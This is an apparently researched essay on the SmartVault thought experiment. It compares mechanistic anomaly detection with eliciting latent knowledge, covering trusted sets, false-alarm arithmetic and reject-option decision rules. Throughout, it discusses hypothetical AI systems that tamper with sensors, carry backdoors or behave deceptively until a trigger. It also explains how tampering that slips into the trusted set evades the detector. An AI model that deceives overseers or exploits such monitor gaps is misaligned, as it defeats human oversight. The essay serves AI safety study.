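# What anomaly detection gives up relative to eliciting latent knowledge

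## Getting answers from a model and flagging its unusual cases

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, even when nobody can check the report. "Latent knowledge" means whatever the model represents internally about the world, whether or not its output shows it. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a more modest technique that flags when a model produces its output for unusual reasons, without determining what is actually going on. Researchers had worried about versions of ELK for a decade before the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe, gave the problem its present name and form in December 2021. The Center turned to anomaly detection within the following year.

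### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the diamond on camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works them instead. The system's central component is a predictor, a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People rate the forecasts, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for an action sequence whose forecast gets a good rating.

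Nobody in this loop inspects the diamond itself, so a plan that swaps it for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture earns the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. Sensor tampering is any change that makes the sensors show a good outcome that hasn't happened. Reading the plan offers little protection because many useful action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. The owner could add cameras that watch one another, which Christiano and colleagues consider sensible but limited. This may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and they dislike the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

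Eliciting latent knowledge starts from information the predictor must already contain. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera halfway through the night. The later footage depends on the tampering, so a predictor that forecasts that footage correctly must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. If the raters could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

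The formal version of the problem begins with an ordinary model $M_\theta$ (an architecture with parameters $\theta$), a loss function that scores its errors, and a training procedure. A solution supplies a modified architecture that can also answer a natural-language question $Q$, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do about as well at the original task. When asked $Q$, it must not give an answer $A$ if it unambiguously "knows" that some other answer $A'$ is better.

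Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know", though much depends on the word. They rely on informal signs, such as whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question and whether tracking it lowers the model's loss. They also restrict themselves to narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and have a clear right answer. This includes whether the diamond is in the room, but not whether an object that an AI assembled atom by atom is "really" a strawberry.

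### Two reporters with the same training score

The natural first attempt is to train a reporter, a component that takes a question and the predictor's internal state and gives an answer. Its training examples come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the truth. For example, a weak AI might run the vault and tamper only in ways that any observer would notice. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly in cases where people can't be sure of the truth.

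Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong by supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human labellers have their own Bayes net, with different variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, the researchers described the mapping between two such pictures of the world as the core difficulty.

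Two different reporters fit the labels. The direct translator computes the human variables from the predictor's variables: it searches the points in space for the diamond, then checks which of the human options the diamond's position falls under. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and infers what a person would conclude from seeing them. On the training examples people always reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. The reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is the case a reporter is needed for.

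Most of the 2021 report is a search for a training method that reliably picks the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues conduct it as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. In one round, the builder has a human operator plan the tampering and then supply the labels. The operator knows which of, say, a hundred weaknesses in the camera software the plan exploits, while an observer may never think of that one. The operator's labels expose a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that checks for all hundred weaknesses using human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

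In another round the builder penalises complicated reporters, aiming to favour the translator over the human simulator. The translator needs only a dictionary from one set of variables to the other, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator.

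The breaker found a counterexample to every strategy that Christiano and colleagues analysed in full, though they did not conclude that the problem was hopeless; Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The idea they were "probably" most excited about, described in an appendix, was to tell the two reporters apart by the reasons their answers are consistent, even where the answers themselves are identical. For example, people expect that a diamond which is in the room at minute ten will most likely be there at minute eleven, and both reporters can give answers that fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because the predictor itself has that structure. Perhaps one internal unit stands for "diamond at minute ten", another for "diamond at minute eleven", and a strong connection links them. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for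 a story that matches what people expect. The difficulty, which the researchers admitted, was that they had no good account of what a "reason" is.

### From reasons to anomalies

In November 2022, Christiano took up this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu. This version no longer uses a reporter. It uses only the predictor and a regularity in its forecasts: on many inputs, it forecasts that the diamond will appear on camera.

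That is a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels, several camera views that agree with one another, and an object whose position and look stay the same from frame to frame. Christiano wants an explanation, $\pi$, that refers only to the model's weights and the inputs, and that shows how this particular computation produces this pattern. This excludes the explanation that engineers trained the predictor to match reality and that reality is like this. On inputs without tampering, $\pi$ is the "normal reason" for the diamond to appear. On a new input, one asks whether $\pi$ still applies.

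Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture does not change. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but this time it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The reason would be abnormal even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave no trace. Christiano is willing to say that, by definition, an action was not a theft if the diamond keeps appearing afterward for the normal reason.

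The general problem needs little notation. Let $f$ be a function from inputs to real numbers. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the predictor expects a safe-looking diamond. Let $D$ be a training set, over which $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and let $x^*$ be a new input. The question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

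comes from the reasons that explain the variation of $f$ on $D$, and how much from new ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast probability $f$ that the diamond will appear safe averages 0.70 on $D$ and is 0.99 for a new plan, a deviation of 0.29. On $D$, the probability rises when the doors are locked and falls when a thief is nearby. If facts of that kind account for nearly all of the 0.29, the case is normal. If they account for only 0.02, and the rest comes from a part of the computation that did not affect $f$ on $D$, the case is an anomaly, even though the forecast probability is high.

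A mechanism is the internal reason a model produces a given output, and it is normal if it accounts for that output on the trusted set. The trusted set, $D$, consists of cases that someone knows or assumes to contain no tampering or misbehaviour. A flag marks a case that the detector classifies as abnormal. The people running the system decide how to respond to a flag. They can discard the plan and choose another, or, as Xu said in a 2023 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, take the system offline and retrain it on the case.

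"Internal reason" is still an informal phrase. The Center's main hope for making it exact is the heuristic argument, which falls short of proof. Someone using this kind of argument treats quantities as independent until a connection between them is pointed out, and then revises the estimate. Christiano also mentions causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour. Since a model may have many mechanisms at once, he also needs a rule for deciding which explanations count as good.

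### The input and the way the model handles it

Ordinary anomaly detection is much older and looks for unusual measurements. Xu gave Filan the example of a widget factory. Nobody there can define a bad widget, but the average one is fine, so the factory measures each widget and discards any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Applied to an AI model, the same method would measure the model's inputs or outputs. Xu worries about behaviour that is bad in ways no available measurement detects, so he wants to look for anomalies in the model's reasoning.

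An input can be unusual without the model processing it in an unusual way, and the reverse is also possible. A model that learned to add during training might receive two numbers larger than any it has seen. The input is a statistical outlier, but the model adds the numbers with the same algorithm as before, so a mechanistic detector should not flag it. Another model might check each day whether it is day 50 yet, behave well if it is not, and act against its operators if it is. The requests on day 50 may be ordinary. But a full explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include that the check always found it was not yet day 50, and on day 50 that step of the explanation fails. Xu would have the detector flag the case at that point, without anyone needing to know what the model is about to do.

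### Why the Center changed course

Part of the answer is that anomaly detection continues the Center's earlier work on ELK. By late 2022, that work consisted almost entirely of the strategy from the appendix, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Anomaly detection adapts this strategy by dropping the reporter and comparing new cases with old ones.

Christiano also had a practical argument. He expected that existing models "do pose hard anomaly detection problems but don't pose hard instances of ELK". For example, a researcher can build a backdoor into a model by training it to do its job properly on clean data and to output large numbers whenever a hidden trigger is present. The model then has two distinct mechanisms, and the researcher can easily score a detector because they know which inputs carry the trigger. ELK had no comparable test case. The Alignment Research Center's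 post proposes miniature vaults, including a grid on which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond in front of two cameras, but Christiano saw very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in worlds that small. Plain training should already produce an honest reporter there, so researchers would learn little about the hard case from its success.

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim of its own, and stops once it sees an opportunity. Christiano hoped that the method could detect this switch, as well as sensor tampering, as a change of mechanism. Xu considers sensor tampering and this kind of deception more alike than researchers had usually assumed, because in both the model has stopped choosing its actions the way it did during training.

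Anomaly detection is a fallback in one respect, since a detector returns a verdict on one question and a reporter would answer many. But Christiano presented MAD as a route to solving ELK and called himself "tentatively optimistic" about it. The 2021 report supports his view. In their discussion of narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues wrote that, for a future in which people look safe, they most wanted to learn whether it came about through the expected chain of causes or through something else. If it was something else, the AI did not have to describe it. The AI could attribute the event to chance, as long as it did not claim that the expected causes were responsible. By that standard, a good detector provides much of what they wanted.

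The Alignment Research Center's later writing makes MAD look less settled than its definition suggests. In October 2024, Jacob Hilton wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that the Center had given up most of the other approaches in the ELK report and regarded MAD as the most promising way to tell mechanisms apart. A colleague's more recent account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists MAD as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner" while the Center works on explaining why models achieve a low loss at all. *A Mike's-Eye View* adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. MAD and ELK are both unsolved problems, so comparing them means comparing what each would provide if it worked.

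Anomaly detection has three disadvantages compared with eliciting latent knowledge. A flag marks a case as abnormal but does not show what is true in it. The detector also needs a trusted set, which someone has to assemble and vouch for. Finally, unprecedented situations have no normal mechanism for comparison, so the method has no basis for distinguishing a good outcome reached in a new way from a bad one.

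## What a flag leaves unanswered

Written as functions, with $Q$ for the question, $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $A$ for the answer and $x$ for a new case, the reporter and the detector look like this:

$$\text{reporter}(Q, z) = A, \qquad \text{detector}_{f,D}(x) \in \{\text{normal}, \text{abnormal}\}.$$

The owner of the vault can change $Q$ at any time, but the regularity $f$ and the trusted set $D$ are built into the detector. To ask about anything else, someone has to choose another $f$, assemble another $D$ and find another explanation.

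### One verdict and many questions

When the detector flags a plan, the owner might want to know whether the diamond will be gone, where it will be, and whether a small change would make the plan safe. A reporter could answer each of these questions, but the detector outputs only the flag.

Several detectors together could recover some of this information. The owner could build one for each place the diamond might be, such as the vault or a robber's pack. Each location would need its own sensor reading (say, a tracking signal that moves with the robber) and its own trusted cases in which that reading was right. If just one of these readings appears, and for its normal reason, the owner has an answer about where the diamond is. If every reading that appears does so for an abnormal reason, the owner learns only that the evidence for each location is unreliable.

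Some requests don't fit this format. Xu told Filan that people could ask an AI for a strawberry or some iron, because both appeared in training, and require that the thing show up in front of them for the normal reason. He was unsure how anyone could ask for a better camera this way. Christiano acknowledged the difference in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, contrasting a single reporter that people can question about a rich network of related concepts with a method for asking about only one reward button.

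This breadth matters less for choosing among plans, though, because the raters that Christiano and colleagues imagine need only one truthful "no" to reject a plan. A single yes-or-no output would therefore be enough if it indicated whether the video shows what is really happening. The detector's output instead indicates whether the diamond appears for the same reason as it did on the trusted set.

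### Mechanism and truth

The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. The table shows the four possible combinations of answers for a plan whose forecast footage shows a safe diamond.

| | The diamond is safe | The diamond only looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal mechanism** | A familiar defence, such as locking the doors. Detector: normal. Reporter: "safe". | Tampering of a kind already present in the trusted set. Detector: normal. Reporter: "not safe". |
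| **Abnormal mechanism** | Benign novelty, such as a new way of trapping the thief. Detector: abnormal. Reporter: "safe". | A new kind of tampering. Detector: abnormal. Reporter: "not safe". |

The detector's verdict depends only on a plan's row, while an honest reporter's answer depends only on its column. A flag therefore shows that a plan is in the bottom row, but not which column it is in.

One of the test cases in the Alignment Research Center's post shows that a detector can be right to flag a true answer. Someone asks a language model whether at least one of two propositions is true, and the model outputs "yes". It does so in the trusted cases because it believes the first proposition, and in a new case because it believes the second. Christiano wants a detector to tell these cases apart, so a flag on the new case would count as a success, even though "yes" is still correct if the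 model is right about the second proposition.

The top row covers plans that raise no flag. The absence of a flag is evidence of safety only to the extent that the trusted set is sound. If the set contains no tampering, tampering is not among the normal mechanisms, and a plan that passes should belong in the left column. If some trusted cases contain tampering that nobody noticed, that kind of tampering is normal by definition, and later plans that use it will pass.

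Ramana Kumar, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's post, doubted that even a sound trusted set would be enough. The explanation $\pi$ describes circuits in the predictor, and these might only resemble a human concept such as object permanence. A group of circuits might track real diamonds throughout the trusted set, then operate in exactly the same way on a new input where the diamond is gone. The explanation would still apply, so the detector would pass the plan. Christiano replied that he had found no concrete example of this and tentatively believed that there were none. He added that nobody could be confident either way until researchers had a satisfactory definition of this kind of explanation.

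His defence against such cases makes each flag weaker evidence of an abnormal mechanism. In his proposed algorithm, the owner assumes that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the safe-looking forecasts on the trusted set. Any collection of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of those forecasts might then be the complete list of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if even one such collection fails to explain it, so the mechanism behind a flagged case may be abnormal but will sometimes be familiar.

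Christiano gives an extreme example in which $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence produce the forecasts. An explanation that leaves out any one kind still covers enough of the trusted set, so a case that depends on that kind is flagged, although nothing about it is new. He considers errors of this sort mild and manageable. The owner can make $\varepsilon$ smaller, or have the AI propose plans whose mix of mechanisms is closer to that of the trusted set.

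### Ten thousand plans

Even an error-free detector would flag many good plans. Suppose the planner finds 10,000 plans whose forecast footage looks safe, and the predictor's internal state encodes which of them tamper with the camera.

| Kind of plan | Number | Perfect detector | Perfect reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe by a familiar mechanism | 8,900 | passes | accepts |
| Safe by a new mechanism | 1,000 | flags | accepts |
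| Tampers with the camera | 100 | flags | rejects |

The detector flags 1,100 plans, of which 1,000 (91%) are safe. The reporter rejects only the 100 that tamper. Yet the detector has classified every plan correctly, because it tests for mechanisms absent from the trusted set, not for tampering. All 1,100 flagged plans use such a mechanism, and the other 8,900 do not. A better algorithm or a more complete explanation of the predictor would therefore not change the count.

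The flags are still informative. One in 100 of the 10,000 plans involves tampering, compared with one in 11 of the flagged plans and none of the rest. An owner with time to inspect only some plans could skip the 8,900 unflagged ones without missing a theft.

The 91% depends on just two of the numbers. If $n$ plans are safe by a new mechanism and $t$ plans tamper, the safe share of the flagged plans is

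$$\frac{n}{n+t}.$$

With 10 new safe plans instead of 1,000, the detector would flag 110 plans, of which 9% would be safe. With 1,000 new safe plans and 10 that tamper, 99% of the flagged plans would be safe. False alarms are therefore most common with a planner that often finds new solutions and rarely cheats, which is the kind an owner would most want. Xu and Christiano hope to reduce $n$ by comparing only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the camera, so that a new defence would count as normal, but they have not shown this works.

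### The cost of abstaining

Whether losing 1,000 good plans matters depends on how much worse off the owner is without them. Abstention means declining to answer or act on a case. Engineers building pattern-recognition systems faced the same choice decades ago, when they had to decide whether a machine that was unsure of its answer should guess or reject the case. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when it should reject.

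Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule in a general form. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the truth is $y$ in case $x$, and let $\ell(y, a)$ be the loss from answering $a$ when the truth is $y$. The best available answer has an expected loss of

$$r^*(x) = \min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, a).$$

If abstaining incurs a loss of $c$, the system should answer when $r^*(x) < c$ and abstain when $r^*(x) > c$. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

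In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The expected loss from answering is then the probability that the best answer is wrong, so the system abstains when its confidence is below $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of abstaining. With $c = 0.1$, it answers only if it is at least 90% confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restricts $c$ to values between 0 and 0.5. With two possible answers, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so a system with $c$ above 0.5 would never abstain. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost, $c(x)$, vary from case to case. The vault needs this version because dropping one of several thousand plans does almost no harm, while doing nothing with a thief in the room may mean losing the diamond.

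To apply the rule to the vault, let $L$ be the loss from carrying out a plan that tampers, $c$ the cost of setting a plan aside, and $p$ the probability that a plan tampers, given what the owner knows. Carrying out a safe plan costs nothing. Going ahead has an expected loss of $pL$, so the owner should set the plan aside when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

For a flagged plan in the example, $p = 1/11$, so setting it aside is worthwhile if tampering is more than 11 times as bad as doing without the plan.

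With a reporter, the owner would know which flagged plans tamper, and would pay $c$ only for those, and only if $c$ was less than $L$. The next table compares the average loss per flagged plan when the owner makes the best use of each method, with $L$ set at 1,000.

| Cost of setting a plan aside ($c$) | Best response to a flag | Loss with detector | Loss with reporter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
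| 1 | Set aside | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 91 | Either | 91 | 8 | 83 |
| 500 | Go ahead | 91 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | Go ahead | 91 | 91 | 0 |

The top row describes an owner who has thousands of other plans to choose from. Abstaining from all 1,100 flagged plans leads to a total loss of 1,100, compared with 100,000 for carrying them all out.

If abstaining carries a loss of 500, abstaining on every flagged plan would be disastrous. The owner might face that loss if a thief was already inside and every plan for stopping the thief was new. Under Chow's rule, the owner should then go ahead and accept a one-in-11 chance of tampering. The flag doesn't change the decision, because the owner would have gone ahead without it. A reporter would still halve the expected loss by identifying the plans to avoid. If abstaining carries a loss of 1,000, neither method helps, because having no plan is as bad as having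 one that tampers.

The loss from having a flag instead of an answer is $(1-p)c$ when $c$ is below $pL$, and $p(L-c)$ when $c$ is between $pL$ and $L$. It is largest at $c = pL$, where an owner who has only the flag is indifferent between acting and abstaining. If $c$ and $L$ both increase by some factor, the loss increases by the same factor.

In practice, an owner would struggle to apply the rule. The figure of one in 11 depends on knowing how many plans tamper, and an owner who could count them wouldn't need a detector. Franc and colleagues also point out that the penalty for abstaining is hard to set when it is measured in different units from the penalty for an error. They analyse an alternative in which the user limits the average loss among accepted cases, then accepts as many cases as possible. They prove that the best strategy is again a threshold on expected loss, with a random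 choice among cases that fall exactly on it.

In the vault, an owner who tolerates no tampering can accept 8,900 plans with the detector and 9,900 with the reporter. If the owner tolerates tampering in 0.5% of accepted plans, the best strategy with the detector is to accept all the unflagged plans and a random 47% of the flagged ones. That adds about 518 plans, of which about 47 tamper. The owner has to choose at random because all 1,100 flagged plans have the same flag.

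Chow's rule and anomaly detection also respond to different kinds of doubt. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the right answer is unclear even though the model may have seen many similar cases, from novelty rejection, where the case is too unlike the training data. Chow's rule is a form of ambiguity rejection. A flag is closer to novelty rejection, although the novelty is in the model's processing and not necessarily in the input. The predictor may have no uncertainty about a flagged plan, because it clearly represents that the thief will replace the camera feed. The owner has the one-in-11 uncertainty because they can't access the predictor's latent knowledge.

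### What overseers can do next

A system with a reject option usually has somewhere to send the cases it rejects. Hendrickx and colleagues describe deferring them to a human expert, which saves time if only a few cases need one. In the vault, the simplest response to a flag is to choose another plan, which requires no expert. The planner in the Alignment Research Center's post chooses only among plans that look safe and that the detector has not flagged. The flagged plan has not been carried out, so the only loss from a false alarm is the difference between the best plan overall and the best unflagged one. If the best plan overall would stop a thief 97% of the time and the best unflagged plan 96% of the time, the false alarm lowers the chance of stopping a thief by one percentage point.

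Christiano believes such a planner could still far outperform people. It could use defences that no human understands, as long as the mechanism that makes the diamond appear on camera stayed the same. This is a good reply for the 10,000 plans, since 8,900 remain. The reply is much weaker when the familiar plans fail together, as they might against a new kind of thief. Xu told Filan that if the AI had never built a wall or manipulated a sensor before, naive anomaly detection would flag both, and the AI could take basically no action.

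If the owner needs some of the flagged plans, someone has to inspect them. Xu described a loop in which the overseers list all the mechanisms that were active in training and flag everything else. They inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the list if it is harmless. The work depends more on the number of mechanisms than on the number of plans. If the 1,000 new safe plans rely on only ten mechanisms between them, ten correct inspections clear them all, and from then on the detector passes the same plans as the reporter.

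Mistakes persist in the same way. An inspector who wrongly approves one tampering plan adds its mechanism to the list, and every later plan that tampers in that way will pass. In the earlier table, that kind of tampering moves from the bottom right to the top right, where the detector can't find it.

Xu thought the loop would be acceptable in a world that changes slowly, where the AI doesn't need to take novel actions that people don't understand and overseers can take their time. If a model has begun to act against its operators, he and Christiano suggest taking it offline and retraining it on the flagged case. But Christiano wrote in the Alignment Research Center's post that some other mechanism would be necessary if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, as it could in some high-stakes situations, or if overseers had no adequate way to supervise the flagged case.

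Shutting a system down can be dangerous whether the purpose is to inspect it or to retrain it. Suppose an AI system is balancing a power grid during a storm when its detector raises a flag. Turning the system off could black out a city. Holding back only the flagged action until someone has examined it could also cause a blackout if the grid needs that action within seconds. Inspection is safer only if the system can keep the grid stable with mechanisms already on the list while people examine the new one. Chow's $c$ has to include the damage done during the wait.

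A deeper problem is that both responses need somebody to judge the flagged case, which is hard to do. Retraining requires deciding whether to reward or penalise the flagged behaviour. If overseers can't tell which of the 1,100 plans involve tampering, penalising them all would train the model to avoid 1,000 sound plans. If they instead reward every plan whose footage looks good, they will reward all 1,100, including the 100 that involve tampering. An inspector deciding what to add to the list has the same problem. Inspectors most need a reporter in the cases that people can't label reliably enough to train one.

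How serious this is depends on what the detector is for. Christiano wrote that eliciting latent knowledge has to work in unfamiliar situations, whereas for deceptive alignment it may be acceptable to flag them and apply oversight. Xu's example was an AI that goes from harmless behaviour to stabbing people, which an inspector would recognise as bad once it was flagged. In the vault, an inspector who responds to the flag sees the same footage of a safe diamond that the raters approved.

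## The need for a trusted set

Someone also has to judge cases before the detector is in use, to assemble the trusted set. The basic method in Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center assumes that this set contains no tampering.

The explanation of normal behaviour can include tampering even if nobody touched a camera in the trusted cases. On an ordinary night, the predictor may assign a small probability to a thief faking the footage. A complete explanation of why it predicts that the camera will show a diamond then includes faked footage as one mechanism among many, with nothing to mark it as the bad one. Christiano's rule is meant to work despite this, as long as the bad mechanisms are rare.

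### Allowing for a little tampering

Suppose there are $N$ separate reasons for the diamond to appear safe, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the safe-looking forecasts on the trusted set. The shares add up to 1. The owner can tell the reasons apart but doesn't know which are bad.

As before, $\varepsilon$ is larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons, and any set of reasons $S$ that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the forecasts is a candidate for the complete set of good ones. Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". Now take a new case $x$ and let $a_k(x)$ be the fraction of its safe-looking forecast that comes from reason $k$. The score of the case is the fraction explained by whichever plausibly good set explains it least:

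$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{S:\ \sum_{k \in S} p_k \,\ge\, 1-\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k \in S} a_k(x).$$

A low score leads to a flag. The rule works because the complete set of good reasons is always one of the candidates. Bad reasons make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the forecasts, so the good ones make up more than $1-\varepsilon$. That candidate contributes nothing to a case that depends entirely on tampering, so the case scores zero.

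The table applies the rule to two invented trusted sets, with $\varepsilon$ at 1% both times.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in set A | Verdict on a new case | Share in set B | Verdict on a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | normal | 90% | normal |
| Locked doors stop the thief | 7% | normal | 5.5% | normal |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 2.5% | normal | 2.5% | normal |
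| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% | abnormal | 2% | normal |

In set A, only two collections of reasons reach 99%. One contains all four reasons, and the other contains the three harmless ones, which cover 99.5%. Both include the doors and the alarm, so a new case that depends on either reason scores 1. The three harmless reasons leave out tampering, so a new case of tampering scores 0. A forecast that came 70% from the doors and 30% from tampering would score 0.7, and the owner would need a threshold to decide whether to flag it.

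Tampering is more common than $\varepsilon$ in set B. The three harmless reasons now cover only 98%, which is too little, so the only plausibly good set is all four. Every later plan that tampers in this way gets a perfect score. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 3% would catch the tampering but would also flag the alarm, since the other three reasons cover 97.5%. The detector catches the tampering without flagging the alarm only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 2% and below 2.5%. To find that range, the owner would have to know how common tampering is.

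When the reasons are separate, the rule tests for rarity. The detector flags a case that depends on a single reason if that reason's share is $\varepsilon$ or less, and passes it otherwise. The combined share of bad reasons still matters because a plan can mix them. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and two kinds of tampering have shares of 0.6% each, either could be left out, but not both, because only 98.8% would remain. A plan that relied equally on both would score 0.5 instead of 0.

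Xu described the same test to Filan with $\varepsilon$ set to one in a thousand. He would look for an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but does not explain its behaviour on the new case. If one exists, the model's behaviour on the new case depends on a part of the model that hardly mattered during training.

Real explanations won't divide neatly into a list of reasons with shares. Christiano was still optimistic about extending the rule to them, provided that choosing part of an explanation is like choosing terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can pick out individual cases at will. If parts could be chosen that freely, somebody could always build a "reason" that covered the whole trusted set and left out the new case, and the detector would flag everything.

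A test of rarity also limits how many harmless mechanisms can count as normal. Each needs a share above $\varepsilon$, and the shares can't add up to more than 1, so there must be fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ mechanisms. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the billion equally common kinds of object permanence fall just outside this limit, so the detector can't tell any one of them from tampering.

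Christiano's two remedies follow from the same arithmetic. If the owner halves $\varepsilon$, no kind of object permanence can be left out and all billion pass, but the trusted set must then contain less than half a billionth of tampering. If the owner instead scores a whole spread of plans that uses the mechanisms in roughly their usual proportions, omitting one kind of object permanence loses a billionth of the total instead of everything. If the spread scores at least $1-\varepsilon$, a plan picked from it at random also has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of depending on tampering.

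### What a million clean cases establish

The owner still needs evidence that $\varepsilon$ is large enough. One source is the number of cases people have checked. Xu told Filan that if an AI has behaved well in a million samples, it can't be misbehaving at a rate much higher than one in a million, because somebody would have seen it.

The usual calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that each case independently has a probability $p$ of containing a bad event. The chance that $n$ cases contain none is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

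$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With a million clean cases, the bound is about three in a million. A model that misbehaved once in a million cases would still produce a clean sample of this size 37% of the time. A model that misbehaved once in a billion cases, a rate Xu also considers, would do so 99.9% of the time. If checked cases were the only evidence, an owner who wanted to set $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion would need three billion clean cases.

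Xu relies on a large sample to reduce false alarms, not to rule out such rare behaviour. When the model does misbehave, the detector flags it because the mechanism is missing from the trusted set. A harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million cases will probably be in the set already, so he expects flagging every new mechanism to produce roughly one false alarm per million cases. More samples would lower the rate further.

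That estimate is sound for one harmless mechanism but can be far too low when there are many. If 10,000 harmless mechanisms each occur once in a million cases, each has a 37% chance of being absent from a trusted set of a million samples, so about 3,700 will be absent. Together, these account for 0.37% of new cases, so the detector will raise a false alarm about once in every 270 cases.

Both the bound and the estimate require new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Xu's model that behaves well until day 50 could pass a million checks in its first 40 days, but those checks would not bound what it does afterward. The cases also have to be independent. A million video frames might consist of 1,000 frames from each of 1,000 nights. If a thief either tampers for a whole night or not at all, the owner has only 1,000 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from three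 in a million to three in a thousand.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors would recognise a bad event. If they notice only a fraction $s$ of all tampering, the bound becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. Inspectors who spot one case of tampering in a hundred can use a million apparently clean cases to rule out rates above three in 10,000. No number of cases can bound the rate of tampering that inspectors can't spot at all, which is the kind the SmartVault's owner is most worried about.

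### How anyone could know that the set is clean

Xu told Filan that he wanted to assume a clean set, and offered to argue about whether that was reasonable. Later in the interview he himself asked, "How do you know that your clean set is clean?" He said this was complicated and that he didn't quite know what was going on there.

He did have a partial idea, which starts from a policy (the part of an AI system that chooses actions) whose parameters are still random. Such a policy can't do anything coherent, let alone hack every sensor, so if the diamond appears on camera while it is in charge, the policy hasn't faked it. The owner could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a more sophisticated policy. This way, the owner judges what an incompetent system was able to do, which is much easier than judging what a clever one did.

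A thief can tamper even when a random policy can't, so the owner still has to keep skilled thieves away while collecting the first trusted cases. Those cases will mostly be quiet nights, and they won't include clever defences because a random policy won't mount any. A competent policy that traps a thief may therefore look as abnormal as one that fakes the footage.

An owner could try to close the gap by training a sequence of policies, each slightly more capable than the last. At each stage, the owner would check the new mechanisms and add them to the trusted set. But a mistake at any stage affects every later one. If each of 100 stages had a 1% chance of letting in a bad mechanism, the chance of at least one mistake would be 63%. Xu acknowledged that somebody must at some point be able to establish that the policy isn't hacking all the sensors.

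He thought the problem became simpler with a predictor that only makes forecasts. The owner then has to worry about tampering by thieves or by whatever proposes the plans, but not by the predictor. Xu called this benign predictor unrealistic in a variety of cases, since a system trained to predict might have aims of its own.

Cleanliness also conflicts with diversity. To avoid constant false alarms, the trusted set needs examples of many harmless mechanisms, including unusual defences against capable thieves. The owner can collect those examples only by letting a capable system act in difficult situations, where it has the most opportunity to tamper and people are least able to notice it. Running a weak system on quiet nights gives a cleaner set, but one that covers very little. There may be no set that is both diverse enough to be useful and clean enough to trust. A deceptive model might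 already have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed, in which case a later and larger betrayal would not be entirely new. It might also have behaved well all along for the same reason that it later misbehaves.

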